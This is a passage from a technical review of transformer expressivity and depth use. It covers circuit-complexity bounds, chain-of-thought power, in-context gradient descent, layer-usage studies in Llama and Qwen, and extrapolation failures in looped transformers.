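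Their theoretical construction doesn't explain the speed either. It runs k Newton iterations in k + 8 layers, one iteration per layer, while the trained network seemed to run three per layer.

The result is easier to reconcile with GD++ than with plain gradient descent. The highest power of the data matrix in the answer is roughly k after k gradient steps and roughly 2ᵏ after k Newton steps. In GD++, each layer transforms inputs that the previous layer already transformed, so the power also grows exponentially with depth. Fu and colleagues mention later work in which a variant of gradient descent reached Newton-like rates this way, by implicitly approximating the inverse.

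A faster method raises the limit but does not remove it. At a condition number of 10,000, 98% of the error in the flat direction remains after 21 Newton iterations from the same kind of starting guess.

### Loops with and without a preset bound

Accuracy on one regression problem is a matter of degree, but computability theory distinguishes more sharply between what programs can compute with a preset number of repetitions and what they can compute without one.

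A LOOP program can only use "for" loops, but a WHILE program can also use "while" loops. Both kinds of program store whole numbers in variables, which they can set to zero or increase by one. The "while" loop allows *unbounded minimization*, which means trying 0, 1, 2 and so on until a number passes a test, then returning that number.

Some searches can be written either as an open-ended loop or as a loop with a preset number of steps. A program that looks for the smallest prime above n can test one number after another until it finds a prime. It could also run a loop of n repetitions, because for any n above 1 there is a prime between n and 2n. A program that looks for an odd perfect number (an odd number equal to the sum of its smaller divisors) has no known bound, because nobody knows whether such a number exists. If none exists, the program runs forever.

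WHILE programs can compute everything that any computer can, but LOOP programs can't compute some functions. The standard example is the Ackermann function, which has a finite value for every input but grows too fast for any LOOP program. In practice, this limit excludes very little. A LOOP program can search a finite set exhaustively without a "while" loop because it can work out the number of steps from the input. For example, it can try all 2ⁿ settings of n switches and pick the best.

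An ordinary transformer is far more restricted than a LOOP program because it applies the same number of layers to every input. The limits of a forward pass come mostly from this constant depth, and much less from the depth being set in advance.

### What a constant depth can compute

Theorists describe these limits with circuits, networks of simple gates that each output 0 or 1. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits with threshold gates can solve in a number of layers that stays fixed as the input grows. A threshold gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the count with a limit. The number of gates can grow no faster than a polynomial in the input length n, such as n³. Roughly, these are the problems that a large number of processors could solve in constant time. TC⁰ is not trivial, since it includes sorting and the multiplication and division of whole numbers,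 according to *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025).

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a constant-depth transformer can't solve any problem outside TC⁰. They assume that its MLPs need little memory and that, for an input of length n, it represents each value with a number of bits proportional to log n, which is enough to point to any position in the input. The bound holds for every setting of the weights, so training can't remove it.

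Horn satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a set of if-then rules and facts is consistent, probably lies outside TC⁰. An ordinary program solves it quickly by deriving one fact after another, but each derivation may depend on the one before. Nobody has proved that such problems are outside TC⁰. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in their survey of these results, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, that it is still unknown whether TC⁰ equals P, the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time. Almost every claim that a constant-depth transformer cannot solve a particular problem in P depends on the assumption that the two classes differ.

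*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) later made the bound exact for transformers that receive extra blank tokens after their input. These tokens allow more parallel computation without adding layers. With a polynomial number of them, slightly idealized transformers of constant depth solve exactly the problems in TC⁰.

### What a little more depth adds

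Some problems that look sequential need only a few more layers as the input grows. Suppose the input is a list of shuffles of five cups, and the task is to find where each cup ends up. Following the shuffles one at a time takes one step per shuffle. But two shuffles in a row amount to a single shuffle, so a network can combine all neighbouring pairs at once, then pairs of the results, and so on. A list of 1,024 shuffles takes 10 rounds, and doubling the list adds one round.

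In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) used this idea to prove that a looped transformer can recognize any regular language if it repeats its block about log n times. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognize by reading from left to right, which includes tasks like tracking the cups. The same number of repetitions lets a looped transformer decide whether a path connects two points in a network. The first round finds all pairs of points joined by a path of at most two links, the second finds all pairs within four links, and the third finds all pairs within eight. If the usual conjectures hold, a transformer of constant depth can't do either task.

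With padding, increasing the repetitions of a block to (log n)ᵈ gives exactly the class TCᵈ, in which circuits may have that many layers. If the exponent d can be any fixed number, the result is NC, the class of problems that parallel computers solve efficiently. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) proves that with a constant number of bits of precision, the same looped models reach only ACᵈ, the corresponding classes without threshold gates.

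In these constructions, the number of repetitions depends only on the length of the input. The network doesn't check whether it has found an answer.

Merrill and Sabharwal tested the depth result by training ordinary, unlooped transformers on a harder version of the cups problem. The shuffles were the 60 even permutations of five objects, known as the group A5, and the lists had up to 1,024 items. For each of seven depths between 6 and 24 layers, they recorded the longest list on which the best model was at least 95% accurate. Doubling that length took about 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 that their unlooped construction needs. Widening the network helped much less, and in six-layer networks, doubling the width added only about seven items to the list.

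### What chain of thought adds

How much a chain of thought adds depends on how the permitted number of tokens grows with the input length n.

| Intermediate tokens | What they are known to make possible | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| About log n | No clear gain over constant depth | TC⁰ |
| About n | All regular languages | Problems solvable in roughly n² time |
| Any polynomial in n | All of P | P |
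| No preset limit | Everything a computer can compute | The same |

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how a transformer can simulate a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, by writing one token per step. Each token records what the machine wrote and how it moved along its tape. To read the tape, the transformer adds up the past moves to find the machine's current position, then attends to the token from the last time the machine was there.

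The original analysis showed that transformers generating a logarithmic number of tokens can solve only problems in L, the class of problems solvable with logarithmic memory. A later result tightened this bound to TC⁰. Generating log n tokens therefore appears to add much less power than repeating a block log n times.

Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that the bottom row needs a different kind of model. The two kinds differ in the same way as LOOP and WHILE programs. In the other rows, the number of tokens is set beforehand as a function of the input length. No such function exists for arbitrary computations, so the model has to run until it produces a special "accept" token, and on some inputs it never will.

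The constructions are idealized. Merrill and Sabharwal assume that attention divides its weight equally among the tokens with the highest score, and they modify the masking and normalization of a standard transformer. Recent work has relaxed some of these assumptions. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof for ordinary softmax attention with logarithmic precision and no limit on tokens. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives a construction that needs precision that grows only as the logarithm of a logarithm. These results show that suitable weights exist without showing that training would find them.

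*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that no preset token budget is enough for every problem, at least among well-behaved budgets that grow as fast as n or faster. For example, raising the budget from n tokens to n^1.01 makes some new problem solvable. The proof uses the fact that Turing machines and transformers with chain of thought can simulate each other with moderate overhead. If transformers could solve with t tokens everything they can solve with t⁹, a Turing machine could solve in t³ steps everything it can solve in t⁹, which contradicts a classical theorem. Padding the inputs then narrows the gap between the two budgets. Unlike the claims about specific problems outside TC⁰, this result doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture about complexity classes.

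### Does this rule out search in a fixed network?

The theorems do not rule out a transformer carrying out a search in one forward pass. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that their bound concerns large enough inputs and exact solutions, and that a transformer may easily solve the same problems when the input is small.

For inputs of bounded size, a large enough fixed network can reproduce any search that halts. There are finitely many such inputs, so the network's depth can be the largest number of steps the search takes on any of them. For example, the earlier program, which stops once the loss is below 0.01, needs at most eleven steps on the inputs 1 and −1 if the labels are a and −a, with a no larger than 200. An eleven-step network could give the same answers by computing the loss after every step and multiplying all later updates by zero once the loss was below 0.01. On the contradictory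 pair, where the program runs forever, the network would return a weight just under 3.

This network tests its objective and acts on the result, even though its depth is constant. It just can't finish early to save computation or continue if the eleventh step fails the test.

The obstacle to brute-force search in a few layers is the size of the network. Trying every setting of 20 on/off switches one after another means testing about a million candidates, and with 100 switches the number of candidates has 31 digits. A network could test them side by side in few layers, but it would need a copy of the test for each candidate. TC⁰ excludes this kind of brute force because it allows only polynomially many gates.

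A fixed number of steps still allows an exhaustive search through polynomially many candidates, provided the candidates don't depend on one another. The proof that padded transformers reach all of TC⁰ relies on such a search. Each blank padding token stands for one way of assigning input positions to the variables of a logical formula. The network evaluates the formula for all the assignments at once, and attention then gathers the results, for example to check whether any assignment makes the formula true.

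For a real model, then, it is more useful to ask how large a problem it can handle at its depth. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 layers, a common depth for smaller language models, are enough to find paths in networks of up to 128 points, and 80 layers in networks of up to 2.1 billion. They call the second limit practically unbounded. However, their construction uses n³ blank tokens for a network of n points, or about 2.1 million for 128 points. For tracking tasks like the cups, they give a limit of 107 tokens at 32 layers, but their layer count rounds the logarithm up, which lowers the limit to 64.

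Transformers' learned behaviour also depends on the size of the graph. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) cites work in which leading language models found paths almost perfectly in small graphs, and other work in which transformers had more difficulty learning the task as the graphs grew.

A problem that is hard in the worst case might still be easy on nearly all inputs. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines the best average accuracy that any constant-depth circuit can reach. For long enough random lists of the A5 shuffles, the paper puts this accuracy at the level of guessing, 1 in 60. For circuits with threshold gates, this result has to rely on the conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than the next class up, NC¹, because an unconditional proof would settle that conjecture. The same limit applies to any constant number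 of forward passes, so a chain of thought has to lengthen with the input to exceed it.

He and colleagues then trained small transformers, most with four layers, on lists of 8 to 128 items. Models that wrote out the running result after each item solved lists of every length, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased those results. Models trained to answer directly did well on short lists, but their accuracy fell sharply beyond a certain length, which increased with the number of layers.

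## Do language models use more layers on harder problems?

An ordinary transformer runs every layer on every input, but some layers may change very little. A model could work out the answer to an easy problem in its early layers and rely on its later layers only for hard problems. This would be a hidden form of adaptive compute, although it wouldn't save any computation.

### What hidden adaptivity would look like

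To some extent, the five-layer network that takes one gradient step per layer already uses its later layers more on harder problems. On the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), each layer halves the remaining error, so the layers add 3, 1.5, 0.75, 0.375 and 0.1875 to the prediction. If the inputs are half as large, as in (0.5, 1) and (1, 2), the loss is flatter and each layer removes only an eighth of the remaining error. The layers then contribute more evenly, but the prediction reaches only about 2.9 when the right answer is 6.

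A *depth score* summarizes the difference. It is the average layer number, weighted by the importance eₗ of each layer l:

d = Σₗ l·eₗ / Σₗ eₗ

If we measure a layer's importance by how much it changes the prediction, the score is 1.8 for the first prompt and 2.7 for the second. The harder prompt depends more on the later layers, even though this network never checks its answer. So using more layers on harder problems wouldn't show that a language model tests its answers. If the score stayed the same as problems got harder, that would be evidence against this kind of step-by-step refinement, provided the harder problems really need more steps.

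### How to measure it

One method is to skip a layer by passing the vectors on unchanged, then see how the later layers and the prediction change. In the five-layer network, skipping layer 3 on the first prompt leaves twice as much error for layers 4 and 5, so each contributes twice as much as before. When steps correct a remaining error, they depend heavily on the steps before them.

The *logit lens* applies the model's final output step to the vector after an intermediate layer. This gives the token the model would predict if it stopped there. The method can miss an answer that the layer encodes in a form the output step can't decode.

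*Activation patching* copies a vector from one run of a model into another. Suppose two prompts differ only in whether someone is a brother or an uncle. Researchers run the "uncle" prompt but, at one layer, replace that word's vector with the one from the "brother" run. If the model then gives the "brother" answer, information about the word had not yet reached the later tokens at that layer. If the model still gives the "uncle" answer, the information had already reached them. Patching the last token's vector instead shows by which layer the information has arrived there.

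### Llama and Qwen on maths and chains of facts

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, ran most of their tests on Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B, with ten problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions. The layers' contributions, relative to the size of the residual stream, dropped sharply around the middle of the network and grew again only in the last few layers. Skipping a layer in the second half affected later layers much less than skipping one in the first half, and it had almost no effect on the computation at later tokens, apart from a few layers at the very top.

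The later layers still matter for the current token. Skipping one changes the next-token prediction about as much as skipping an early layer does, and the logit lens shows the prediction approaching its final form from around the midpoint. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the layers refines the next token's probabilities, with each layer working mostly independently of the others. In a chain of gradient steps, skipping one step would change all the later ones, so this is decent evidence against such a chain in the second half of Llama on GSM8K. But GSM8K problems don't require fitting a rule to examples in the prompt, so the result is only weak evidence about in-context regression.

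They then tested whether models rely more on later layers for harder problems. They used MATH, a dataset of problems graded by difficulty, and MQuAKE, whose questions require a known number of facts, or "hops". They measured a layer's importance by how much skipping it affected later layers at later tokens. With 20 questions at each level, the depth score did not rise with difficulty or the number of hops.

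Another test replaced one token's vector with an uninformative average, layer by layer, to find how deep into the network the answer still depended on that token. In arithmetic problems, all the tokens mattered about equally until the middle of the network. If the model had worked through the operations in sequence, the numbers needed for later operations should have stayed relevant into later layers.

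Alibaba's Qwen 3 models used more of their layers than Llama did, and the 32-billion-parameter version used all of them. But the number of layers again did not seem to depend on the problem. Csordás and colleagues found no evidence of dynamic computation in any of these pretrained models and suggest that the models use a fixed circuit and a fixed amount of computation for every input.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended this work to the older Qwen2.5 family. They define effective depth as the layer where a model switches from building new features to refining its prediction, and they locate this switch in three ways. For the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B, it comes at the following fractions of the network's depth:

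| Sign of the switch | HellaSwag (everyday sentence completion) | GSM8K | AIME 2024 (competition maths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers start to strengthen existing features | 69% | 73% | 73% |
| Logit-lens prediction is over halfway to the final one | 95% | 91% | 94% |
| Top five logit-lens tokens start to match the final five | 97% | 94% | 95% |

On two of the three measures, the switch comes slightly earlier for competition maths than for finishing an everyday sentence. Models trained to write long chains of thought also showed no increase in effective depth, which suggests that they reason better by writing more rather than by doing more in each forward pass.

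Hu and colleagues acknowledge that these measures are crude. In one small model, the second measure put the switch at layer 1 for GSM8K and layer 24 for AIME. The first measure did move slightly later in all three 14-billion-parameter models, from layer 26 or 27 on HellaSwag to between 30 and 32 on the two maths sets. It didn't move further from school maths to competition maths, so the shift may reflect the type of task more than its difficulty.

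### Differences from token to token

Averages over a whole answer can hide a lot of variation between tokens. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used a refinement of the logit lens that learns a separate translation for each layer. In two 32-layer models, words like "the" first became the top prediction around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so just before layer 20. For facts with three-token answers, such as "New York City", the first token emerged around layer 27 in one of the models, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12.

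A correct prediction at an early layer can be luck rather than the result of a finished computation. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions are among the ten most common tokens, because the model has very little context. If the next word is "the", this default may be right by chance. Gupta and colleagues found the same ordering when they recorded the last layer at which a token rose to the top instead of the first, so early luck doesn't fully explain it. Still, "the" and a noun differ in how predictable they are, and predicting the noun needn't involve a longer chain of reasoning.

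### Chains of family relations

In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) controlled the length of the chain directly, from 2 to 10 hops, with 100 test stories for each length. Each prompt gives a series of family relations and stops just before the answer. For example, given that Michael has a son, John, who has a sister, Elizabeth, the model must complete the statement that Elizabeth is Michael's "daughter". Every answer is a single token, so the model can't write out steps.

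The pretrained models tested had up to 14 billion parameters. In several of the larger ones, including Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, logit-lens accuracy began to rise several layers earlier on short chains than on long ones. In most of the smaller models, it began to rise at the same layer for every chain length, but those models were also poor at the task.

Patching gave a second sign of adaptivity. In longer stories, information about a relation generally began to spread to other tokens at an earlier layer. Curth and colleagues take this to mean that models use more layers to combine information when the chain is longer.

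That evidence is weaker than it looks. The main patching stories originally contained only brothers and sisters, and a brother's brother is usually another brother, so extra hops made the stories longer without requiring much more reasoning. In the longer stories, information also began to reach the last token at an earlier layer, which suggests that the process partly moved to earlier layers instead of using more of them. In a second set of stories with more varied relations, the process still started earlier in longer stories, but information no longer reached the last token earlier.

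Later layers can replace a correct answer that appears at an earlier layer. Phi-4-Reasoning reached up to 50% accuracy on ten-hop chains at intermediate layers but 10% at the final layer, where the top token was often a blank to fill in. Curth and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the prompt's format, which differs from the format used in the model's later training.

### Training a model to use its depth

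The evidence became clearer when Curth and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 of these stories. They either updated all the weights or used LoRA, a more restricted method, on the attention weights only. Under both methods, patching showed that the models used more layers to combine information from longer chains. With full fine-tuning, correct answers also appeared in later layers for longer chains, most clearly in the larger models. With LoRA, they appeared at about the same layer for every chain length.

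Full fine-tuning had a cost. The models lost their general language ability, and their accuracy fell on chains of 11 to 15 hops, longer than any in training. The LoRA models kept their language ability and handled these longer chains without loss. Curth and colleagues suggest that a model which has learned to spend its full depth on the training problems has none left for longer ones. This would resemble the regression networks, whose learning rates training tunes for a particular number of steps. (The longer stories may also contain shortcuts, since the family trees have only three generations and the extra hops are mostly siblings.)

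The fine-tuned models also began combining relations before they reached the end of the story, and stored partial results at the intermediate names. A forward pass can therefore spread a chain of steps across the prompt's tokens as well as the layers.

Csordás and colleagues found a similar effect of training. Transformers they trained from scratch on arithmetic used later layers for later steps of a calculation, but fine-tuning a Llama model on the same kind of problems produced mostly marginal changes. They inspected only a few examples by hand, but both studies suggest that transformers can adapt how much depth they use and that ordinary pretraining produces little of this adaptation.

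### Why the studies disagree

Curth and colleagues suspect that the earlier studies lacked the control needed to detect the effect. A competition problem can be hard because it needs an unusual idea, which doesn't necessarily take more consecutive steps. HellaSwag, GSM8K and AIME also differ in subject and style. This is a good objection to the comparison by Hu and colleagues and to the MATH result, but a weaker one to the MQuAKE result, because difficulty there is also measured in hops.

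Answer length also matters. If an answer includes its working, a harder problem can lead to more text without making each token much harder to predict. Averaging over all tokens then dilutes the few that need deep computation. Csordás and colleagues partly guarded against this by recording the largest effect across tokens, so averaging is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The depth score also measures a layer's effect on *later* tokens, so it would barely register extra work at the position that produces the answer. The logit-lens test on family relations measures exactly that position. A model could therefore have a flat depth score and still need more layers to reach the answer to a longer chain. With only 20 questions per level, the earlier study could also have missed a small effect.

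### How many steps fit into one answer?

Another approach is to ignore the layers and measure what models can solve when they have to answer immediately. Memorized associations make this difficult. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of naming the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model is supposed to use her birth year to find the host country, but it may have just seen her name near "United States" many times. They therefore exclude questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training data.

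Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided the problem by fine-tuning models on invented facts. The models, which included GPT-4o, failed to combine two invented facts without writing out the steps, but could succeed when one was real. Two steps are very few for a network with dozens of layers, so the obstacle must have been something other than depth.

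Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, tested longer chains with a path-finding task. Several branches of equal length lead out from a starting point. The prompt lists all the links and names the end of one branch, and the model must immediately give the first point on that branch. The branches look alike near the start, so a model can only beat guessing by tracing the links between the starting point and the named end.

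| Model and training | Longest path without written steps |
|---|---|
| Eight-layer transformer trained from scratch | 3 steps |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4, examples in the prompt only | 7 steps |

These figures come from a lenient test, since a model passes if it does detectably better than chance for at least one number of branches. The researchers tested GPT-5.4, a March 2026 model, with hidden reasoning switched off and could not fine-tune it, so its true limit may be higher. Models trained to write out the path backwards from the target solved 20-step problems, the longest in the study, after only 20 training updates.

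The number of layers doesn't explain these limits, since making the small transformer deeper did not help. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which small transformers learned at least 15 steps because their training also included shorter paths. In the new study, each model trained on a single path length and learned only from whether its final answer was right. Models that had learned a shorter length did better than chance on paths of up to eight steps, even though none could learn from eight-step problems directly. So the main difficulty was finding the procedure in training, and models that found it could carry it out for a few more steps.

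The mistakes on longer paths look like those of an iterative procedure that ran out of steps. For the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, 95% of the errors were points on the correct branch but too far along it, as if the model had traced the path back from the target and stopped before reaching the start. The share was smaller in more capable models, which Xu and colleagues think may have learned several strategies at once. These wrong answers were not directly linked to the starting point, as a correct answer must be. The prompt listed every link, so a simple check would have exposed the error.

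## Does repeating the same layers keep improving the answer?

When Xu and colleagues tested language models on long paths, many wrong answers looked like those of a procedure that had run out of steps. A looped transformer can take more steps because its user can repeat its block any number of times. Extra steps help only if the block has learned an update rule that keeps working as it is repeated. Training could instead produce a routine that gives a good answer after the number of repetitions used in training and a worse one after any other number.

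### How a loop works

The repeated block is a single layer or a short stack of layers. In a common design, each iteration computes

new state = F(state + p)

where F is the block and p holds the prompt's original vectors. After the last iteration, the model reads its answer from the state.

Adding p every time is called input re-injection. Without it, the prompt enters only at the start, and the block can't recover anything it overwrites. For example, in the gradient-descent construction by von Oswald and colleagues, each layer subtracts part of the fit from the label slots, so the original labels are gone after the first layer.

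One layer repeated 12 times has a twelfth of the layer weights of a 12-layer network because every iteration uses the same weights, but it takes about as long to run. The loop also can't use a different step size at each iteration, and having a separate step size for each layer helped the five-layer regression networks.

### Repeating a layer trained for one step

Von Oswald and colleagues tested repetition on their simplest network, a single linear attention layer that had learned one gradient step. When they applied the layer repeatedly, the loss quickly diverged. It also diverged under ordinary gradient descent with the learning rate that works best for a single step.

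They then multiplied every update by a damping factor of 0.75. With this change, the loss fell steadily over 50 steps, and the layer closely matched gradient descent throughout. With weaker damping, gradient descent was slightly more robust than the layer.

The best single step can be a bad one to repeat. Suppose there are twenty equally common regression tasks with one weight each, all starting with the same prediction error. Nineteen have a curvature of 1 and one has a curvature of 4. A gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the error by 1 − η on the nineteen and by 1 − 4η on the other. The average squared error after one step is lowest at a rate of about 0.66. This rate overshoots on the task with curvature 4, multiplying its error by −1.63, but a smaller rate would add more squared error on the nineteen than it would remove on that task.

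| Times applied | Average squared error, rate 0.66 | With damping of 0.75 (rate 0.49) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 6.6 | 0.04 |
| 50 | about 8 × 10¹⁹ | 0.003 |

Damping makes the first step slightly worse and all the later ones much better. The trained layer had therefore learned a direction that works at every step, but a step size suited to applying the layer only once. This is decent evidence that it had learned a real update rule. However, the experimenters added the damping after training, and nothing in the network would have reduced the step size when the loss began to rise.

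The two-step recurrent network, which learned the faster variant GD++, should run into a different problem, because GD++ also shrinks the inputs at every iteration, which flattens the loss. If γ is 0.1, its formula reduces a curvature of 1 to about 0.09 after 50 iterations. By then, the share of the remaining error that each iteration removes is less than a tenth of what it was at the first, so further repetition may still help, but by less each time.

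### Training a block to be repeated

The obvious remedy is to repeat the block during training too. *Looped Transformers are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms* (2023) starts from the idea that if a loop imitates a convergent algorithm, its answer should improve or level off with more iterations. Its training method therefore applies the regression loss after several different numbers of iterations, according to *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* (Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues, 2024). A loop that gave a good answer at only one of those iteration counts would score badly.

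Looped models trained this way learned linear functions, sparse linear functions (in which most weights are zero), decision trees and small neural networks from examples in the prompt. They performed about as well as standard transformers with more parameters. As they ran longer on the same prompt, they converged to a good solution. These were small models on synthetic data, but the result shows that training can produce a loop that still gives good answers when run past its usual length.

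Gatmiry and colleagues then asked what training does to the simplest loop, one linear attention layer repeated L times. They restricted its weights to a vector u and a matrix A, which serves as a set of learning rates. They proved that average loss is lowest when u = 0 and A is close to the inverse of the inputs' covariance. Because the covariance describes how much the inputs vary in each direction, this choice of A evens out the curvature of a typical prompt. With these weights, the loop takes exactly L steps of preconditioned gradient descent.

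This theorem's result comes largely from the restriction on the weights. When u is zero, *every* choice of A gives some form of preconditioned gradient descent, so training only sets the step sizes. The learned block is guaranteed to carry out L iterations of gradient descent only if its layers have this restricted form, although the review *Context Collapse* describes it as "necessarily" doing so.

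Gatmiry and colleagues also prove that an idealized version of training, with infinitely small steps, gets close to the best A. The proof fixes u at zero and assumes the inputs vary equally in all directions. The result isn't trivial, because the training loss isn't bowl-shaped.

In their experiments with ten-dimensional inputs, models trained with only two or five iterations kept improving when they ran for many more, both on data like the training data and on inputs with a different covariance. The researchers take this as a sign that the models learned a good iterative algorithm, but they leave open why it happens.

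Their formula for the training loss may show part of the reason. After L iterations, the error along each direction is (1 − c)ᴸ times its starting value, where c is the curvature after rescaling by A. The loss is the sum of the squares of these factors, averaged over prompts. If c is above 2, the factor grows in magnitude with every iteration, so overshooting adds much more to the loss when L is larger.

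In the example with twenty tasks, training with two iterations instead of one lowers the best rate from 0.66 to 0.47. The steep task converges only if the rate is below 0.5, so two training iterations are enough here to produce a step that never makes any task worse, however often the block repeats it.

Gatmiry and colleagues guarantee that protection on unfamiliar data only if the curvature in every direction stays below twice its typical value in training. Beyond that limit, each iteration overshoots by more than the last.

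### How much can extra iterations gain?

The theorem about the best A also needs a very long prompt. For inputs with d dimensions, it requires the number of examples n to satisfy

8Ld²/√n ≤ 2^(−2L)

With ten dimensions, this means about 655 million examples for two iterations and 17 trillion for five. The experiments worked with far fewer, sometimes with fewer examples than dimensions, so the requirement comes from the method of proof rather than the model.

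Huang, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, raise a related objection. The proof by Gatmiry and colleagues guarantees only that the final loss falls to about d^(5/2) · L · 4ᴸ/√n. This bound rises with every added iteration and is always higher than the loss of about d²/n that a single gradient step achieves, so the proof doesn't show that looping helps. The objection doesn't show that looped models perform badly, since the actual loss can be far below an upper bound. In Gatmiry and colleagues' experiments, more loops did lower the loss.

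Huang and colleagues then prove a much better bound for the same restricted layer, with inputs that vary equally in all directions. The number of examples only has to exceed d by logarithmic factors. If the number of iterations is proportional to log d, training can bring the loss below any chosen power of 1/d.

A rough calculation shows where the logarithm comes from. In a prompt with n examples, the curvatures differ from 1 by around √(d/n). At a learning rate near 1, each iteration multiplies the remaining error by about this amount, and so multiplies the loss by about d/n. The loss starts at d, so after L iterations it is roughly

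d × (d/n)ᴸ

if we ignore constants and logarithmic factors. For ten dimensions and 1,000 examples, this gives 0.1 after one iteration, 0.001 after two and 0.00001 after three. Each iteration removes a fixed share of the loss, so reaching a small power of 1/d takes a number of iterations that grows with log d.

When the data are less evenly spread, progress depends on the condition number κ. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Bypassing the Exponential Dependency*, consider a loop that keeps a running estimate of the hidden weights in its state. The prompt contains the usual examples and a number α, and the model has to output a vector whose dot product with the hidden weights is α. After T iterations, the error is at most

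|α| · exp(−T/2κ)

so it keeps shrinking however long the loop runs. To guarantee an error below 1% of α, the bound requires about 9.2κ iterations.

| Condition number | Where it comes from | Iterations for a guaranteed error below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.62 | Average for 128 random examples in four dimensions | 15 |
| 4.57 | Average for 16 random examples in four dimensions | 43 |
| 100 | The earlier prompt with a steep and a flat direction | 922 |

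Chen and colleagues set the weights of this loop by hand, so their result doesn't show that training would find them. A bigger problem is that their proof sets the step size to one divided by the steepest curvature of the prompt at hand, so every prompt needs its own. Something outside the attention weights has to measure the prompt and choose a safe step size beforehand. That is why their model needs no knowledge of how the inputs are distributed, which they present as an advantage over the model of Gatmiry and colleagues. Their experiment runs gradient descent directly and compares its error with the bound, so it doesn't test a transformer.

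### When extra iterations make the answer worse

Researchers knew from earlier architectures that a network can get worse when it runs for too long. In 2021, Gilton and colleagues pointed out that image-reconstruction networks unrolled for a small, fixed number of iterations make significant errors if they run for more. In 2022, Bansal and colleagues found that recurrent networks trained on small puzzles could solve larger ones by iterating for longer, but broke down after many iterations, a problem the researchers called "overthinking".

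Bansal and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by giving the network the puzzle again at every iteration, so that it couldn't lose it, and by changing the training so that the network couldn't tie its behaviour to a particular iteration number. Their networks were not transformers, but looped transformers failed in similar ways in tests from 2026.

*Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) provides the clearest case, using blocks that recover paths in a graph. A block trained with three iterations on paths of four points could exactly recover paths of 16 points after six iterations, but failed with fewer or more. The paper calls the range of iteration counts in which extra computation helps the *extrapolation window*.

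The block had learned something more general than a three-step routine, since it solved problems four times as large as those in training. But what it learned could not be repeated safely, because one iteration too many spoiled an exact answer.

*Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) reports that chance also plays a large part. It compares models on adding binary numbers longer than those in training. Ordinary transformers with 3 or 60 layers all degraded sharply, and their results hardly varied between training runs. The best looped models stayed accurate on much longer numbers, but the accuracy of others with the same design collapsed just beyond the training lengths. The standard deviation across runs was 0.087 for looped models that always took 20 iterations and 0.122 for those whose number of iterations matched the input length, compared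 with 0.009 and 0.005 for the ordinary transformers.

These collapses probably don't come from a poor choice of iteration count, because the accuracy curves already show each model at its best iteration. Some training runs seem to have produced a procedure for addition, and others a routine that works only for familiar lengths. An operator who measured accuracy only on the training lengths couldn't tell which one a model had learned.

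A model can apply a rule correctly many times and still fail at later iterations. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) tests looped models that follow arrows in a graph of eight points, one arrow per iteration. The researchers added a fixed adjustment to the state before every iteration and trained it over 16 iterations. On a held-out set of graphs, accuracy was 97.42% for iterations 9 to 16 but 35.11% for iterations 17 to 32.

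With only eight points, the route must start repeating within eight moves, so the later iterations require only moves the model has already made. The most likely explanation is that small errors build up in the state until the block can no longer process it correctly. The experiment tests the loop together with the added adjustment, so it is weaker evidence about plain looping.

### What a single iteration learns to do

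The number of iterations used in training can also change the procedure a model learns. In *Inside the Loop* (2026), looped transformers learn to follow a permutation, a rule that sends each item in a set to another, for several hops. In most training runs, a model with enough iterations took about one hop in each. With too few, it learned to take several hops per iteration. The researchers could read the intermediate items from the model's state, and they confirmed by patching that the model used them.

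This is good evidence that loops can learn real step-by-step procedures without any training signal for the intermediate steps. Ordinary networks with the same effective depth and eight times as many parameters didn't learn the task under identical training. They needed a lower learning rate or direct supervision of their intermediate layers. However, one more iteration may perform one hop in one model and several in another, even if both have the same architecture, so an operator can't work out the right number of iterations from the problem alone.

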